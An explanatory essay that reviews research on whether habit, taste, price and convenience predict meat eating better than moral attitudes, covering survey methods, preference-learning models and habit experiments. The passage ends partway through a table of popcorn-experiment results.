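# Habit, taste, price and convenience as drivers of meat eating, and what they reveal about values

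## What the claim says and the terms it needs

Psychologists, economists and nutrition scientists who study food choice have given meat particular attention because many people eat it while saying they care about animals, a mismatch psychologists call the meat paradox. For example, a shopper who said in a survey that farm animal welfare matters to her might go to her usual supermarket and buy the same kind of chicken breasts she bought last week.

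A common explanation for why a shopper buys chicken is that she buys it most weeks (habit), she likes it (taste), it costs little (price), and she can pick it up from a shelf she passes anyway and cook it in twenty minutes (convenience). The claim is that these four drivers explain the purchase better than her moral attitudes do. A driver here is anything that changes how much meat a person eats. A moral attitude is a judgment about how people ought to treat animals, or whether eating them is acceptable.

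The Conversation's *What meat eaters really think about veganism* makes a strong form of the claim, that price, taste and convenience drive food choices and that for most people "ethics and environmental impact simply do not enter into it". The article reports a September 2018 survey of 1,000 UK adults in which 73% considered veganism ethical, while 77% called it inconvenient and 61% said it was not enjoyable. These figures fit the claim but don't establish it, because a person can call veganism ethical and also think that eating chicken is acceptable. The 73% may therefore include few people who buy against their own judgment. Researchers also dispute the ranking of the drivers. In *Associations of food motives with red meat and legume consumption*, ethical concern and taste were both weakly linked to red meat consumption, and the link with ethical concern was nearly as strong. *Personality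 traits and meat consumption* cites studies in which omnivores' beliefs about the ethics of eating meat strongly predicted how much of it they ate.

Some accounts add that the four drivers are non-evaluative, meaning that they influence what people eat without any judgment by the eater that the outcome is good or right. The first claim can be true without this one. Liking the taste of chicken, for example, looks much like judging that chicken is good to eat.

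### Predictor, cause, reason and value

The word "explain" can mean four different things, one of which is "predict". A predictor is a variable that helps a researcher guess how much meat a person eats. *Barriers to and Facilitators of the Consumption of Animal-Based Protein-Rich Foods* reports a survey of 351 older adults in which those who agreed more strongly that meat is tasty, affordable and convenient ate it more often. Demographic and lifestyle characteristics alone did not significantly predict how often they ate it. These beliefs can help a researcher guess how often another older adult eats meat, but the survey does not show that making meat less convenient would lower anyone's intake.

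Convenience drives meat eating only if changing it changes how much meat people eat. Researchers quite easily move from finding that a factor is associated with meat eating to treating it as a cause. *An Investigation of Meat Eating in Samples from Australia and Germany* found that people who thought meat tasted nicer ate more of it and were less willing to cut down, and reported this under the heading "People Eat Meat Because They Like the Way It Tastes". That may well be true, but people who grew up eating meat every day may also have come to like it by eating it, which would produce the same association.

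A cause can also fail to be a predictor. If every shopper in a survey pays the same price for chicken, price cannot explain why some buy more than others, yet doubling it might halve what they buy. A survey may therefore find no role for price only because everyone sampled faced the same one.

A reason is the explanation a shopper gives for her choice when asked. She may be right about herself, or she may give whatever answer sounds sensible. *Why They Eat What They Eat* compares 18 eating motives among omnivores, vegetarians and vegans in Germany, and the researchers concede that they could not settle whether their questionnaire had captured motives or some other factor. Moral reasons can also come after the meal. The Conversation describes an experiment in which participants ate either nuts or beef jerky and then reported how much moral concern they felt for cows. Those who ate jerky reported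 less. One snack is a small intervention, but the result shows that eating can influence attitudes, so researchers who find a link between the two in a survey cannot attribute all of it to the attitude.

Finally, a value is something a person cares about and would stand by on reflection, unlike a passing want. It need not show in what they buy. In the Food Standards Agency's UK study *Psychologies of Food Choice*, participants who were cutting down on meat and dairy often felt highly conflicted, worrying about animals or the environment while also trying to meet needs such as taste and health. Such a person can buy chicken every week and still value animal welfare. Whether the purchase also expresses a value is a philosophical question that depends on what it means to value something.

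### How researchers measure meat intake

Comparing the influence of drivers and attitudes requires a figure for how much meat people eat, and that figure depends heavily on how it is measured. Most studies ask a single question, such as how many days a week a person eats meat with the main meal. Many do not ask about eating at all. *Two Sides of the Same Coin* cites a systematic review of experiments on meat consumption in which fewer than 1% of studies observed people avoiding meat, while about 67% measured intentions, willingness or desire. Intentions are a poor substitute for observed behaviour. *A rapid review of the evidence on the factors underpinning the consumption* (Gillison, Lannon and colleagues, 2021) reports that between 12.8% and 25.5% of the UK public were willing to cut down on meat and dairy. Women and higher socio-economic groups were more willing, but studies of what people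 did not show this difference strongly.

Dietary labels mislead in another way. Storz, Huber and Koeder (2026), in *A US‐Based Epidemiological Analysis Reveals Large Discordance*, used American survey data on 15,489 people from 2007 to 2010. About 2.2% called themselves vegetarian, but half of those reported eating meat or fish on at least one of two recorded days. A single day's food record was also misleading, because 14% of the sample had eaten no meat or fish, and most of them just happened not to that day. *Personality and Meat Consumption Among Romantic Partners in Daily Life* points out that a label may partly capture how people want to see themselves. Such a label is itself close to a moral attitude, so a study that uses it to measure behaviour will make attitudes look like better predictors than they are.

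Diet diaries come closer to what people actually eat. Respondents write down everything as they eat it, usually for three or seven days, which is laborious for them and for the researchers. *Comparison of Three Dietary Assessment Methods to Estimate Meat Intake* (Stewart, Bianchi and colleagues, 2022) measured the meat intake of the same 115 adults in Oxford in three ways. Breaking every dish in a seven-day diary into its ingredients gave an average of 132 grams a day. The estimate was 30 grams lower when the researchers counted the diary's meat meals and multiplied by a standard portion, and 34 grams lower when they asked people afterwards how often they had eaten meat. Much of the gap arose because the standard portion was about 20 grams too small. The shortfall was also larger for people who ate more meat, so the simpler methods understated the differences in intake that a study of drivers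 tries to explain.

Even careful food diaries rely on people's own reports. Venables, Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Measurement error in total energy intake*, checked four-day diaries from 770 participants in the UK's national diet survey against doubly labelled water, a drink containing traceable isotopes that lets researchers work out how much energy a person burns. The diaries understated energy intake by 27%. That figure covers all food and can't be assumed to hold for meat, because the error is uneven. In *Predictive equation derived from 6,497 doubly labelled water measurements*, the shortfall grew as the reported share of protein in the diet rose. Checking diaries against other kinds of self-report doesn't help much either. Ravelli and Schoeller (2020), in *Traditional Self-Reported Dietary Instruments Are Prone to Inaccuracies*, note that recalls, diaries and frequency questionnaires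 agree strongly with one another, but that all three contain systematic reporting errors when compared with biological markers.

Participants may also change what they eat or report once they guess that a study is about meat, which can inflate the link between meat and attitudes. *Meating Conflict* tried to prevent this by disguising its topic. Its 555 German participants recorded 7,485 meals over six days by ticking ingredients from a list of 13 categories, which included meat alongside others such as potatoes and fruit.

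Sales records don't depend on people's memory or their wish to give a polite answer, and they can include the price paid. But they show what households buy in shops, while the claim is about what individuals eat at meals. Sawczuk, Greatwood and colleagues (2026), in *The impact of calorific screening thresholds and weight status*, compared the loyalty-card records of 642 UK shoppers with a food questionnaire. They divided each household's purchases among its members by recommended calorie intake, so a 30-year-old woman living with a partner and a three-year-old was assigned 36% of everything. Across all 642 shoppers, the two sources did not agree on any nutrient. For energy they agreed only among the 299 people whose share of the purchases came to at least 1,000 calories a day, and for protein only among the 184 with at least 1,500. Shoppers below these thresholds were presumably eating food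 from elsewhere. According to *A systematic review of supermarket automated electronic sales data*, a supermarket may account for only 63% to 67% of its loyal customers' household food spending.

### From a receipt to a preference

Economists can infer a shopper's preferences from what she buys, without asking her. If she could have bought a pack of meat-free pieces at its price but bought the chicken at its price, she prefers the chicken at those prices. Her revealed preference is the ranking that her choices imply, given the options and prices she faced. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) explain that this appeals to theorists because any ranking that obeys certain consistency rules can be written as one number per option, its utility.

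Machine-learning researchers have built the same idea into preference learners, programs that infer what people want from what they choose. Recommender systems are a familiar case, and so are the reward models that developers use to train chatbots on people's comparisons between two answers. Since nobody chooses with perfect consistency, these programs need a rule that links scores to imperfect choices. The standard one is:

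P(i) = exp(b·U_i) / sum over j of exp(b·U_j)

P(i) is the probability that the person picks option i, and U_i is the score the learner gives that option. The exponential function exp makes every score positive, and dividing by the total over all the options j makes the probabilities add up to 1. The parameter b measures how reliably the person picks the option with the higher score. *Limited or Biased* (2022) gives an example with three actions, in which all three are equally likely at b = 0 and only the one with the highest score is likely at b = 10.

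Suppose the learner scores the chicken 1 and the meat-free pieces 0. With b = 1, the chance of chicken is exp(1) / (exp(1) + exp(0)), or 2.72 / 3.72, which is 73%. The chance is 95% with b = 3 and 50% with b = 0.

A preference learner does this calculation in reverse, starting from the shopper's choices. If the shopper bought chicken on 45 trips out of 50, the odds are nine to one, so b times the gap between the two scores must equal the natural logarithm of 9, about 2.2. The receipts determine only that product. A gap of 2.2 with b = 1 fits them exactly as well as a gap of 1.1 with b = 2, so a learner usually assumes a value for b and calculates the gap.

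### Noise and bias

In the formula, "noise" means that the shopper sometimes picks the option with the lower score, more often when the two scores are close or b is low. Noise favours neither option. If chicken has the higher score, noise can lower its share of her purchases from 100% towards 50%, but never below 50%. As long as b is above zero, the option she buys most often has the highest score.

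Once we include her moral attitude, we can suppose that the meat-free pieces are the better option by her own standards. Noise in her choices cannot then explain the receipts. Even if she chose by tossing a coin, the most noise the formula allows, the probability of her buying chicken at least 45 times out of 50 would be about two in a billion, so the learner will conclude that she prefers chicken.

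That conclusion depends on the shape of the errors as well as on the data. *Measuring Economic Preferences in the Presence of Noise* (2026) models a person who values an item at an exact sum of money, and who takes money instead of the item when the offer exceeds that sum plus a random error. If the errors only have to average zero, many small ones in one direction can balance a few large ones in the other, so she can choose against her preference most of the time.

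A systematic bias is an influence that repeatedly pushes choices in the same direction. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2016) gives the example of someone who smokes every day while wishing to quit. A program that treats each cigarette as noise around a preference will predict the next one very well but may still get wrong what the smoker values. The paper also simulates a diner who ends up at a doughnut shop two times out of three and at a vegetarian café the third time. A standard learner infers a preference for doughnuts. The paper's own model, which allows for people who give in to whatever is close at hand, put the probability that the diner preferred the café at 0.59. It reached this modest lean only because the researchers had built that kind of weakness into it.

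### U, b or neither

One option is to include habit, taste, price and convenience in U. The shopper enjoys chicken and would rather keep her money, and both count towards how good the purchase is for her. On this reading, her receipts accurately reflect what she wants, and her moral attitude also counts, but with a small weight.

The learner could also lower b for purchases made on autopilot, which may be poor evidence of preference. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (Horter, Markham and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar method for chatbot training. A language model estimates the probability that a person's preferred answer reflects a cognitive bias, and b falls towards zero as that probability rises. The trained models then favoured biased answers less often. But the researchers tested the method on questions with a known best answer, and the choice to buy chicken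 has none. Somebody would first have to decide that habit or taste is a bias. Lowering b also cannot change which option the learner infers is preferred. If the learner sets b at 0.1 for all 50 trips, a 90% share of chicken implies a score gap of 22 instead of 2.2, so it infers a stronger preference for chicken.

Finally, a driver might belong in neither. It might need its own term, a constant push towards the chicken that is separate from how good the chicken is for her. If the meat-free pieces score 1 point higher and the push is worth 3.2 points, then with b = 1 she still buys chicken 90% of the time. Or it might change which options the formula should add up. A shopper who never walks down the aisle with the meat-free pieces has not rejected them, and her receipts show only her choices between packs of chicken.

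Each of these accounts fits the same 45 receipts. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point to a proof that, without some assumption about the kinds of error people make, we cannot even rule out from a person's choices that she is working to frustrate her own preferences. Deciding where to put a driver therefore takes evidence from outside the receipts about how that driver affects the buyer.

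## What predicts how much meat people eat

Every month since February 2020, Kansas State University has used an online survey, the Meat Demand Monitor, to ask US residents why they buy meat. Each monthly sample has more than 2,000 people (more than 3,000 in recent years) and reflects the national population. Over 190,000 people had answered by the end of 2025, according to *Meat Demand Monitor*, a summary of the survey's first six years by the agricultural economists Tonsor and Bina.

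### What buyers put first

Each respondent gets a list of 12 attributes and has to mark four as most important when buying protein, four as least important and four as in between. An attribute's score is the share of respondents who put it in the top group minus the share who put it in the bottom group. *Meat Demand Monitor* (Tonsor, 2026) reports that in August 2026, 48% of respondents put price in their top four and 22% put it in their bottom four, so price scored 0.26. If people filled in the form at random, every attribute would score about 0.

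Taste, freshness, price and safety held the top four places in all 79 months from February 2020 to August 2026, according to Tonsor (2026), in *What Matters When Consumers Buy Protein*. Animal welfare, environmental impact, origin, and whether the animal received hormones or antibiotics stayed at the bottom throughout. Economists call these credence attributes because buyers can't check them even after eating the product. In 2025, 59.1% of respondents put taste in their top four and 12.6% put it in their bottom four, while 12.1% put environmental impact in their top four and 64.9% put it in their bottom four. Taste also scored higher than price, at 0.42 compared with 0.30, in Kansas State University's *Meat Demand Monitor* (2025) for October 2025.

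The survey gets part of its funding from the Beef Checkoff and the Pork Checkoff, which collect levies from US producers to pay for research and promotion, so the meat industry has an interest in the results. But the researchers publish the questionnaires and the raw data, so outsiders can check the ranking. Any industry influence is more likely to have affected the choice of questions than the figures.

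Of the four drivers, only taste and price rank at the top. Convenience has never been in the top four. Habit could not appear there, because the ranking covers attributes of the chicken and habit is a fact about the buyer. A shopper who buys the same pack every week would probably mention taste or price if asked why, so the ranking provides no evidence on how much habit matters.

It also doesn't measure how much people care about anything in absolute terms. A shopper who cares a great deal about animal welfare, but slightly more about eight other things, has to put it in her bottom four, so her answer looks the same as that of someone who doesn't care about animals at all. This makes changes over time harder to interpret. Between 2020 and 2026 the score for price rose by 0.049 and the score for environmental impact fell by 0.062. Animal welfare also fell, but its decline wasn't among the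 three that were statistically significant. Tonsor concludes that affordability and personal benefit crowded out claims about society. Part of this could be a result of the survey's format, since a household that has become poorer and moves price into its top four has to move something else down, even if it cares about animals exactly as much as before. Tonsor and Bina do find that price matters much more to people whose finances have got worse.

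The animal welfare item concerns whether the animal was "raised using animal friendly means", which assumes that the buyer is choosing between animal products. Someone who thinks it is wrong to eat animals at all has no obvious way to say so. A high score for taste also doesn't imply a high intake of meat, because a person can put taste and price first and then buy lentils. The ranking is good evidence of which features guide Americans' choice among protein products, but it doesn't show how much meat they eat.

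Shorter lists produce a similar order. The Center for Food Demand Analysis and Sustainability (2025) at Purdue University asked American and Australian adults to split 100 points among six attributes of food in general. In October 2025, taste, affordability and nutrition each received between 20 and 26 points in both countries, availability received 13 or 14, and environmental impact and social responsibility received 8 or 9 each. The same three attributes ranked highest in the center's later US survey (Center for Food Demand Analysis and Sustainability, 2026). The list has no separate entry for animals, so respondents who care about them presumably have to use social responsibility.

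Ethical concerns come last in the forced ranking, while in the points version the environment and social responsibility together get 16 to 18 points, more than availability and not far below nutrition. Neither result is more correct, but a researcher who offers people only four to seven factors decides in advance how many of them are ethical, and can't learn anything about the factors left off the list.

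### Habit and reported intake

Researchers can measure several factors separately and see which best tracks how much meat people say they eat, instead of asking people for their reasons. They usually use regression, which finds the weighted sum of the factors that comes closest to the outcome. The weights, or coefficients, are often standardised. A standardised coefficient of 0.5 for attitude means that, with the other factors held fixed, a person whose attitude is one standard deviation above average will be about half a standard deviation above average in reported meat eating.

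Most of this research starts from the theory of planned behaviour, which the psychologist Icek Ajzen developed in the 1980s. In this theory, what people do depends mainly on what they intend to do, and their intention depends on three things:

- their attitude, meaning how favourably they view the act
- subjective norms, meaning what they think people who matter to them expect
- perceived behavioural control, meaning whether they think they are able to do it

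Habit is not on the list. Researchers add it in order to see whether it explains anything that intention does not.

In *Individual motivations for limiting meat consumption*, Zur and Klöckner (2014) gave a paper questionnaire to 210 adults in Trondheim, Norway. They combined Ajzen's theory with norm activation theory, about when people act on their moral norms, and protection motivation theory, about how people respond to threats such as illness. Meat-eating habits strongly predicted how much meat participants said they ate. Participants with a stronger intention to cut down said they ate less, and moral beliefs, health beliefs and attitudes predicted that intention.

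Moral beliefs therefore did matter in Trondheim, but they affected meat eating less directly than habit did, which makes their influence look smaller. Suppose, using invented numbers, that people whose moral beliefs are one standard deviation stronger than average are 0.4 standard deviations above average in their intention to cut down, and that people one standard deviation above average in intention eat 0.4 standard deviations less meat. Stronger moral beliefs would then go with only 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16 standard deviations less meat. If a researcher puts moral beliefs and intention into the same regression for intake, moral beliefs may get a coefficient of zero, because their whole effect comes through intention. A reader who looked only at that regression could easily conclude that morality was irrelevant.

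The Trondheim result is only suggestive. Zur and Klöckner used a convenience sample that doesn't represent Norwegians, and they acknowledge that some of their scales were mediocre. *Reduction of Meat Consumption* (2012), a master's thesis based on the same three theories and a survey of 209 people in Trondheim, also found that meat-eating habits make it harder to cut down. The two studies are so alike that they probably use the same survey, so the thesis adds little independent support.

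Rees, Bamberg and colleagues reported three further studies in 2018. In the first two, with 227 and 212 participants, attitudes to eating less meat and the perceived ease of doing so explained about 60% of the variance in intentions to cut down. But among the same participants, habit strength was the strongest correlate of how much meat they said they ate.

Perceived ease is also close to convenience, one of the four drivers. Someone who thinks it would be hard to eat less meat may be thinking about the shops near her home or the recipes she knows. So part of the 60% may reflect practical considerations rather than attitudes.

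The third study was an experiment with 192 people on implementation intentions, which are plans that tie an action to a situation, such as "if I go to the canteen on a weekday, I will take the vegetarian dish". Rees, Bamberg and their colleagues concluded that such plans can be an effective way for people to meet a goal of eating less meat. A plan like this gives no new reason to eat less meat, so if it helps, some people who already wanted to cut down were failing to do what they intended. That fits the view that habit gets in the way. The study doesn't show whether their reasons were moral, since people also cut down for their health or to save money.

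### A study in which habit added nothing

A two-wave survey in the UK led to a different conclusion about habit. The researchers recruited 808 people for what they described as a study of climate change attitudes and behaviours. After they removed people who already ate no meat, 737 remained, and 468 of them answered a second questionnaire four weeks later. Most questions used seven-point scales, and the survey measured several factors, including attitude, intention and habit, with a single question each.

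Gender explained about 2% of the variance in people's intentions to eat less meat, and attitudes, norms and perceived control together explained another 54 percentage points. Attitude had by far the largest coefficient, at 0.52. Intention added 27 percentage points to the explained variance in the behaviour people reported four weeks later. Past behaviour added a little more, and habit added nothing significant. The final model explained 57% of the variance in intentions and 31% in later behaviour.

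The difference from Trondheim may come mostly from the outcome measured. The second questionnaire asked how often people had reduced their purchase and consumption of meat in the previous four weeks, not how much they had eaten. Someone who eats steak every day but skipped it six times could give a high answer, while someone who eats chicken once a week and carried on as usual would answer "not at all" despite eating far less meat. The researchers point out that earlier work in which habit was a good predictor had predicted eating, while theirs predicted cutting down. They add that cutting down requires people to resist their routines, which might be when attitudes and norms help most.

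There are other reasons to expect intention to predict meat eating well in this study. People who said in the first questionnaire that they planned to eat less meat may have wanted to report that they had, and nobody observed their meals. The recruitment notice also said the study was about climate change, which could have put environmental reasons in participants' minds before they answered anything. The researchers suggest a similar explanation for why habit didn't hold back people's intentions.

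All of the variables in this study correlated positively with one another, including habit, which the researchers describe as buying meat automatically and without conscious thought. So people with stronger meat-buying habits were more likely to intend to cut down, and more likely to say later that they had, which is the opposite of what one would expect.

Perhaps heavy buyers have more to cut. Someone who buys bacon twice a month has little reason to plan a reduction, while someone who buys meat on every shopping trip may have heard about it from a doctor. Some respondents may also tend to choose high numbers and others low numbers whatever the question, which would push every correlation upwards.

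Participants may have taken the habit questions to be about buying *less* meat, as most of the other questions were. They gave a mean of 2.87 for how often they bought meat while grocery shopping, on a seven-point scale from "never" to "all the time", and 3.08 for how automatic it was. Both means are below the midpoint, which is surprisingly low for a sample that contained only meat eaters. That reading would also explain the positive correlations, because people who routinely avoid meat would also intend to go on avoiding it. This is a guess, and the published description of the items doesn't support it. But as long as the sign of the correlation is unexplained, the finding that habit added nothing is weak evidence against the studies in which habit came first.

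Even if the questions worked as described, the test made it hard for habit to show a separate effect. Habit and past behaviour correlated at 0.72, so each accounts for about half of the variance in the other (0.72 squared is 0.52). In a regression that includes both, habit's contribution is only what it explains beyond past behaviour, which was itself a significant predictor.

### Attitudes to what?

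The attitudes behind the 54% in the UK study and the 60% that Rees and Bamberg reported need not be moral ones, so these figures don't show that moral attitudes are powerful. The UK question asked how favourably people would view buying or eating less meat. Somebody could answer "very favourable" because meat is expensive, because of cholesterol, or because of the climate. The question about norms referred to the climate, and none of the study's main measures mentioned animals.

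Like this study, other research on meat that uses Ajzen's theory has usually relied on one overall attitude score, without separating beliefs about ethics, the environment and health. The University of Bonn's *why do we not reduce our meat intake* did separate them. It found that attitude, norms and perceived control all influenced the intention to eat less meat. Within attitude, beliefs about health, such as lowering one's risk of heart disease, were particularly relevant, while beliefs about animal welfare and the environment were less so. Similarly, in earlier research on beef in Ireland, attitudes to eating beef were the strongest predictor, and they reflected concerns about health and enjoyment but not about animal welfare or the environment.

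Zur and Klöckner did find a separate role for moral beliefs, so the evidence is mixed. But an attitude that predicts meat eating well may mostly concern a person's own body or budget. If so, attitudes can predict how much meat people eat better than habit does, even if the same people's moral attitudes predict it only weakly.

Recent work has not settled how moral attitudes compare with the four drivers as predictors of meat eating. Caso, Trinchera and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a healthy and sustainable diet*, applied Ajzen's theory to people in Western countries who eat excessive amounts of red and processed meat. The group suits research on improving health, but it is less useful for the comparison because it excludes people whose moral views had already led them to eat little or no meat.

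### The people these samples leave out

The UK study also removed vegetarians, reasonably, since people who eat no meat can't cut down. But if moral attitudes have their largest effect on whether someone eats meat at all, a study of meat eaters will miss most of that effect.

In *Meat Morals*, De Backer and Hudders (2015) surveyed 299 people and found that vegetarians, flexitarians (people who eat meat only some of the time) and full-time meat eaters differed in their attitudes to animals. This is the clearest evidence that such attitudes are linked to diet.

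Leaving out people who eat no meat can greatly reduce how much of the variation in meat intake moral views explain. Imagine 100 people, of whom 92 think eating animals is acceptable and eat an average of 130 grams of meat a day. The other eight think it is wrong. Four of them eat no meat, and the other four average 110 grams. Among the people who eat meat, intake varies around these averages with a standard deviation of 60 grams. Moral views explain about 10% of the variance in intake across the whole group, but less than 0.5% if a researcher drops the four people who eat no meat.

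Excluding vegetarians would also make habit a somewhat weaker predictor of meat eating, because they would score lowest on a scale of meat-eating habits. But habits still vary a lot among the remaining people, whereas moral views in this example hardly vary.

The example uses four non-eaters in a hundred because the American figures suggest roughly that share. In August 2026, 8% of the Kansas State respondents called themselves vegan or vegetarian, but Tonsor and Bina note that at times half of the people who choose these labels also report eating meat the day before. Such a small share of non-eaters also limits the argument for moral attitudes. Even if attitudes perfectly explained who eats no meat, most of the variation in how much meat people eat would remain among everyone else.

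If researchers deliberately recruit vegetarians until they make up a third of the sample, attitudes to animals will explain a much larger share of the differences in meat eating than they do in the general population. Comparing diet groups is a good way to show that they think differently about animals, but it can't show what share of a country's meat consumption depends on those attitudes.

### Why the comparison is uneven

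Even with everyone included, a regression compares the scores that people get on questionnaires, and the questionnaires treat habit and morality differently.

Habit questions are usually about the behavior the researcher wants to predict, such as buying meat while grocery shopping, but moral questions are often much broader. Someone can sincerely agree that animals deserve protection and think this has no bearing on whether she buys chicken, because she believes farmers protect their animals well enough or that painless slaughter does no harm. Psychologists have long known that an attitude predicts an act better when the two are equally specific. In the UK study, the attitude question, the intention question and the follow-up were all about buying less meat, and the links were strong. A fair comparison would ask people whether *they* would be doing something wrong by buying meat this month.

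The quality of the scales matters just as much, because every questionnaire score contains some error, and error weakens correlations. The observed correlation equals the true correlation multiplied by the square root of the product of the two scores' reliabilities. A score's reliability is the share of its variation that is not due to error.

Suppose the true correlation with meat intake is 0.5 for moral attitudes (ignoring the minus sign) and 0.4 for habit, and the measure of intake has a reliability of 0.8. If a single vague question about morality has a reliability of 0.5, its observed correlation will be 0.5 × √(0.5 × 0.8), or about 0.32. If a good habit scale has a reliability of 0.9, its observed correlation will be 0.4 × √(0.9 × 0.8), or about 0.34, so habit will wrongly appear to be the better predictor. Measurement error could also work against habit, as it may have done in the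 UK study, which used a single habit question. Small differences between the coefficients of two scales therefore mean little unless we know how reliable each scale is.

Habit scales have another advantage as predictors. People can hardly agree that they eat meat without thinking about it unless they eat it often. The scale therefore partly measures past behaviour, which is a good predictor of almost any future behaviour. When people report their habits and their intake in the same sitting, as in the Trondheim study, a strong link between the two is almost inevitable. It would appear whether people ate meat out of routine or because they loved it and had therefore eaten it every day for years.

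Habit's strength as a predictor can also hide the influence of other factors. For example, a woman might decide at 20 that she is uncomfortable with eating animals and cook mostly vegetarian food from then on. At 40, her low score on the meat habit scale will predict her low intake very well. Her moral attitude will add almost nothing to the prediction because it affects her intake through the habit. A regression that holds habit fixed would make her attitude seem irrelevant, even though it is the reason for the habit.

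Moral attitudes also look more influential than they are, because part of their link with intake comes from eating meat changing the attitude, as the jerky experiment showed. Other experiments have found that people are more likely to deny that an animal has mental capacities when reminded that it will become food. Adjusting in this way might also make meat eaters' attitudes more alike. If nearly all of them persuade themselves that eating meat is fine, their answers will hardly differ, so their attitudes can't explain why some eat twice as much as others.

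### Where "predicts better" holds

The claim is strongest for habit, and for the amount of meat that meat eaters say they eat. In Trondheim and in the first two studies by Rees, Bamberg and their colleagues, habit was a stronger predictor than the other measures, though its overlap with past eating probably inflates its lead. These results don't depend on how people rank their own reasons, so they are separate from the evidence in the Kansas State survey.

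The evidence for taste, price and convenience comes more from what buyers say. Buyers clearly rank taste and price first, although taste was barely ahead of ethical concern in the study of food motives and red meat mentioned in the previous section.

Attitudes predict intentions to eat less meat better than habit does, although much of what the attitude scales measure may be concern about health. The case for habit over attitudes looks weakest for whether people eat meat at all, since attitudes to animals clearly distinguish those who do from those who don't. Because few people eat no meat, moral attitudes can be a good guide to who is vegetarian but a poor guide to whether a given meat eater has chicken twice a week or every day.

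## How habit produces meat eating

In several surveys, habit predicted people's reported meat consumption better than their attitudes did, partly because habit scales also measure past eating. Habit is a driver in its own right only if repetition keeps a person buying chicken after her original reasons have weakened or disappeared.

### From a reason to a routine

Wood and Neal (2007), in *A New Look at Habits and the Habit–Goal Interface*, explain how that could happen, using examples such as a person who buys a newspaper with her coffee every morning. At first she buys it because she wants the news or has time to kill. After enough mornings, ordering the coffee or seeing the barista makes her reach for the paper without having to think about the news.

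The same steps could apply to chicken. A shopper first buys a pack because her children will eat it and it cooks in twenty minutes. She goes to the same supermarket after work every Thursday and reaches the chicken shelf just after the vegetables. Her memory gradually links the shelf to picking up a pack, until seeing the shelf is enough to make her reach for one. If her children then move out, or she reads about how farmers raise chickens and is troubled by it, seeing the shelf still prompts her to buy. She can stop herself, but that takes attention and effort, which she may not have at six in the evening.

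Animal experiments show the last step most clearly. A rat learns to press a bar for a food pellet, and researchers then make the pellet unappealing, either by feeding the rat until it is full or by pairing the pellet with a toxin. A rat with little training soon stops pressing, but one that has pressed the bar many times keeps pressing at first.

Wood and Neal leave open how the cue produces the act, which matters for whether habit is non-evaluative. The shelf and the act may become linked only because they have so often occurred together. Alternatively, the pleasure of past dinners may become attached to the shelf, so that seeing it makes the shopper want to buy without thinking of any particular dinner. Her brain would then store something like a running average of how good those dinners were. A habit of this kind contains an evaluation, but one that can be out of date. Suppose, with invented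 numbers, that each dinner moves the stored value 5% of the way towards how good that dinner was. If chicken dinners have always been worth 10 and are suddenly worth 0, the stored value is still 9.5 after the first bad dinner, and takes 14 of them to fall below 5.

Most habits also match what people want, since people usually repeat things they had a reason to do. Wood and Neal report an analysis of 33 studies in which stronger habits correlated at 0.43 with more favourable goals for the same behaviour. In diary studies where people noted each behaviour they wanted to change, only about a quarter of those behaviours were strongly habitual. So a shopper who buys chicken out of habit may well endorse the purchase.

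Some psychologists think that habits still work through goals. On their view, seeing the shelf reminds the shopper, perhaps without her noticing, that she needs a quick dinner, and that goal brings chicken to mind. They cite an experiment in which students who often cycled were quicker to judge whether a bicycle was a realistic way to reach a place if the researchers had first primed a goal such as getting to class. Wood and Neal object that making this judgment is different from getting on a bicycle. On the goal-based view, a shopper who finds the chicken sold out should pick up another quick dinner, while a purely habitual shopper would have no substitute ready. Wood, Mazar and Neal (2021) think the dispute has lasted because people assume that behaviour must be either completely goal-directed or completely unaffected by goals. They would rather find out when goals guide behaviour and when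 habits do.

### How long a habit takes to form

In *How are habits formed* (2009), Lally, van Jaarsveld and colleagues followed 96 volunteers, mostly postgraduate students, for 84 days. Each chose a healthy behaviour to do at the same point each day, such as eating a piece of fruit with lunch. They were supposed to report daily whether they had done it and rate how automatic it felt, using statements such as "I do without thinking". The ratings added up to a score between 0 and 42.

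For many volunteers the score rose quickly at first and then levelled off. The researchers fitted this curve to each person's scores:

y = a − b·exp(−c·x)

Here y is the automaticity score on day x, a is the level at which the score settles, b is the distance from the starting score to that level, and c is how fast the gap closes. The median values were a = 35, b = 30 and c = 0.042. A person with exactly those values would go from 5 to about 12.6 in the first week but gain only about 0.6 in the week after day 60, so early repetitions produce most of the gain.

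The median time to get 95% of the way to the plateau was 66 days, with a range of 18 to 254 days. The longest times are extrapolations, since the study lasted only 84 days. The figures come from the 39 people whose scores fitted the curve well, out of 82 who supplied enough data. Many of the others had done the behaviour less consistently, so 66 days is roughly how long a habit took to form among the volunteers who formed one.

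Missing a single day lowered the score by an average of 0.29 points, and the volunteers made up the loss once they resumed. If an established meat habit is at least as robust, one meat-free day a week would barely weaken it. This is an inference, because the study covered only how people form habits, not how they break them. None of the volunteers was trying to form a habit of eating meat, which most people pick up as children over thousands of meals.

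Lally and colleagues also point out that their questionnaire measures whether an act feels automatic, and a practised act can feel automatic while still serving a goal. To tell a habit from an unnoticed goal, researchers have to change what the act is worth to people and see whether they keep doing it.

### The stale popcorn experiment

In *The Pull of the Past*, Neal, Wood and colleagues (2011) used popcorn to study habitual eating. They recruited 98 people at a campus cinema just before a film and told them the study was about personality and taste in films. Each person got a free box of popcorn, randomly assigned to be either an hour or seven days old, and sat apart from the others to watch 15 minutes of trailers. Another 60 people got the same popcorn in a campus meeting room, where they watched music videos. The researchers weighed the boxes before and after, then asked everyone how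 much they had liked the popcorn and, as a measure of habit, how often they ate popcorn at the cinema.

People disliked the stale popcorn whatever their habits, rating it 2.60 out of 7 on average in the cinema, compared with 3.51 for the fresh. If liking determines how much people eat, everyone should have eaten less of the stale popcorn.

In a second experiment, with 89 people at the cinema, the researchers gave out popcorn boxes with a handle that kept one hand busy, so that some people had to eat with the hand they didn't normally use. That should interfere with a practised movement without changing the taste. The table shows estimates, in percentage points, of how much less (or more) of the box people with weak, average and strong habits ate when the popcorn was stale than when it was fresh.

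| Habit of eating popcorn at the cinema | Experiment 1: cinema | Experiment 1: meeting room | Experiment 2: usual hand | Experiment 2: other hand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | −30 | −11 | −12 | 0 |
| Average | −20 | −17 | −1 | −6 |
| Strong | −10 | −23 | +9 | −13 |

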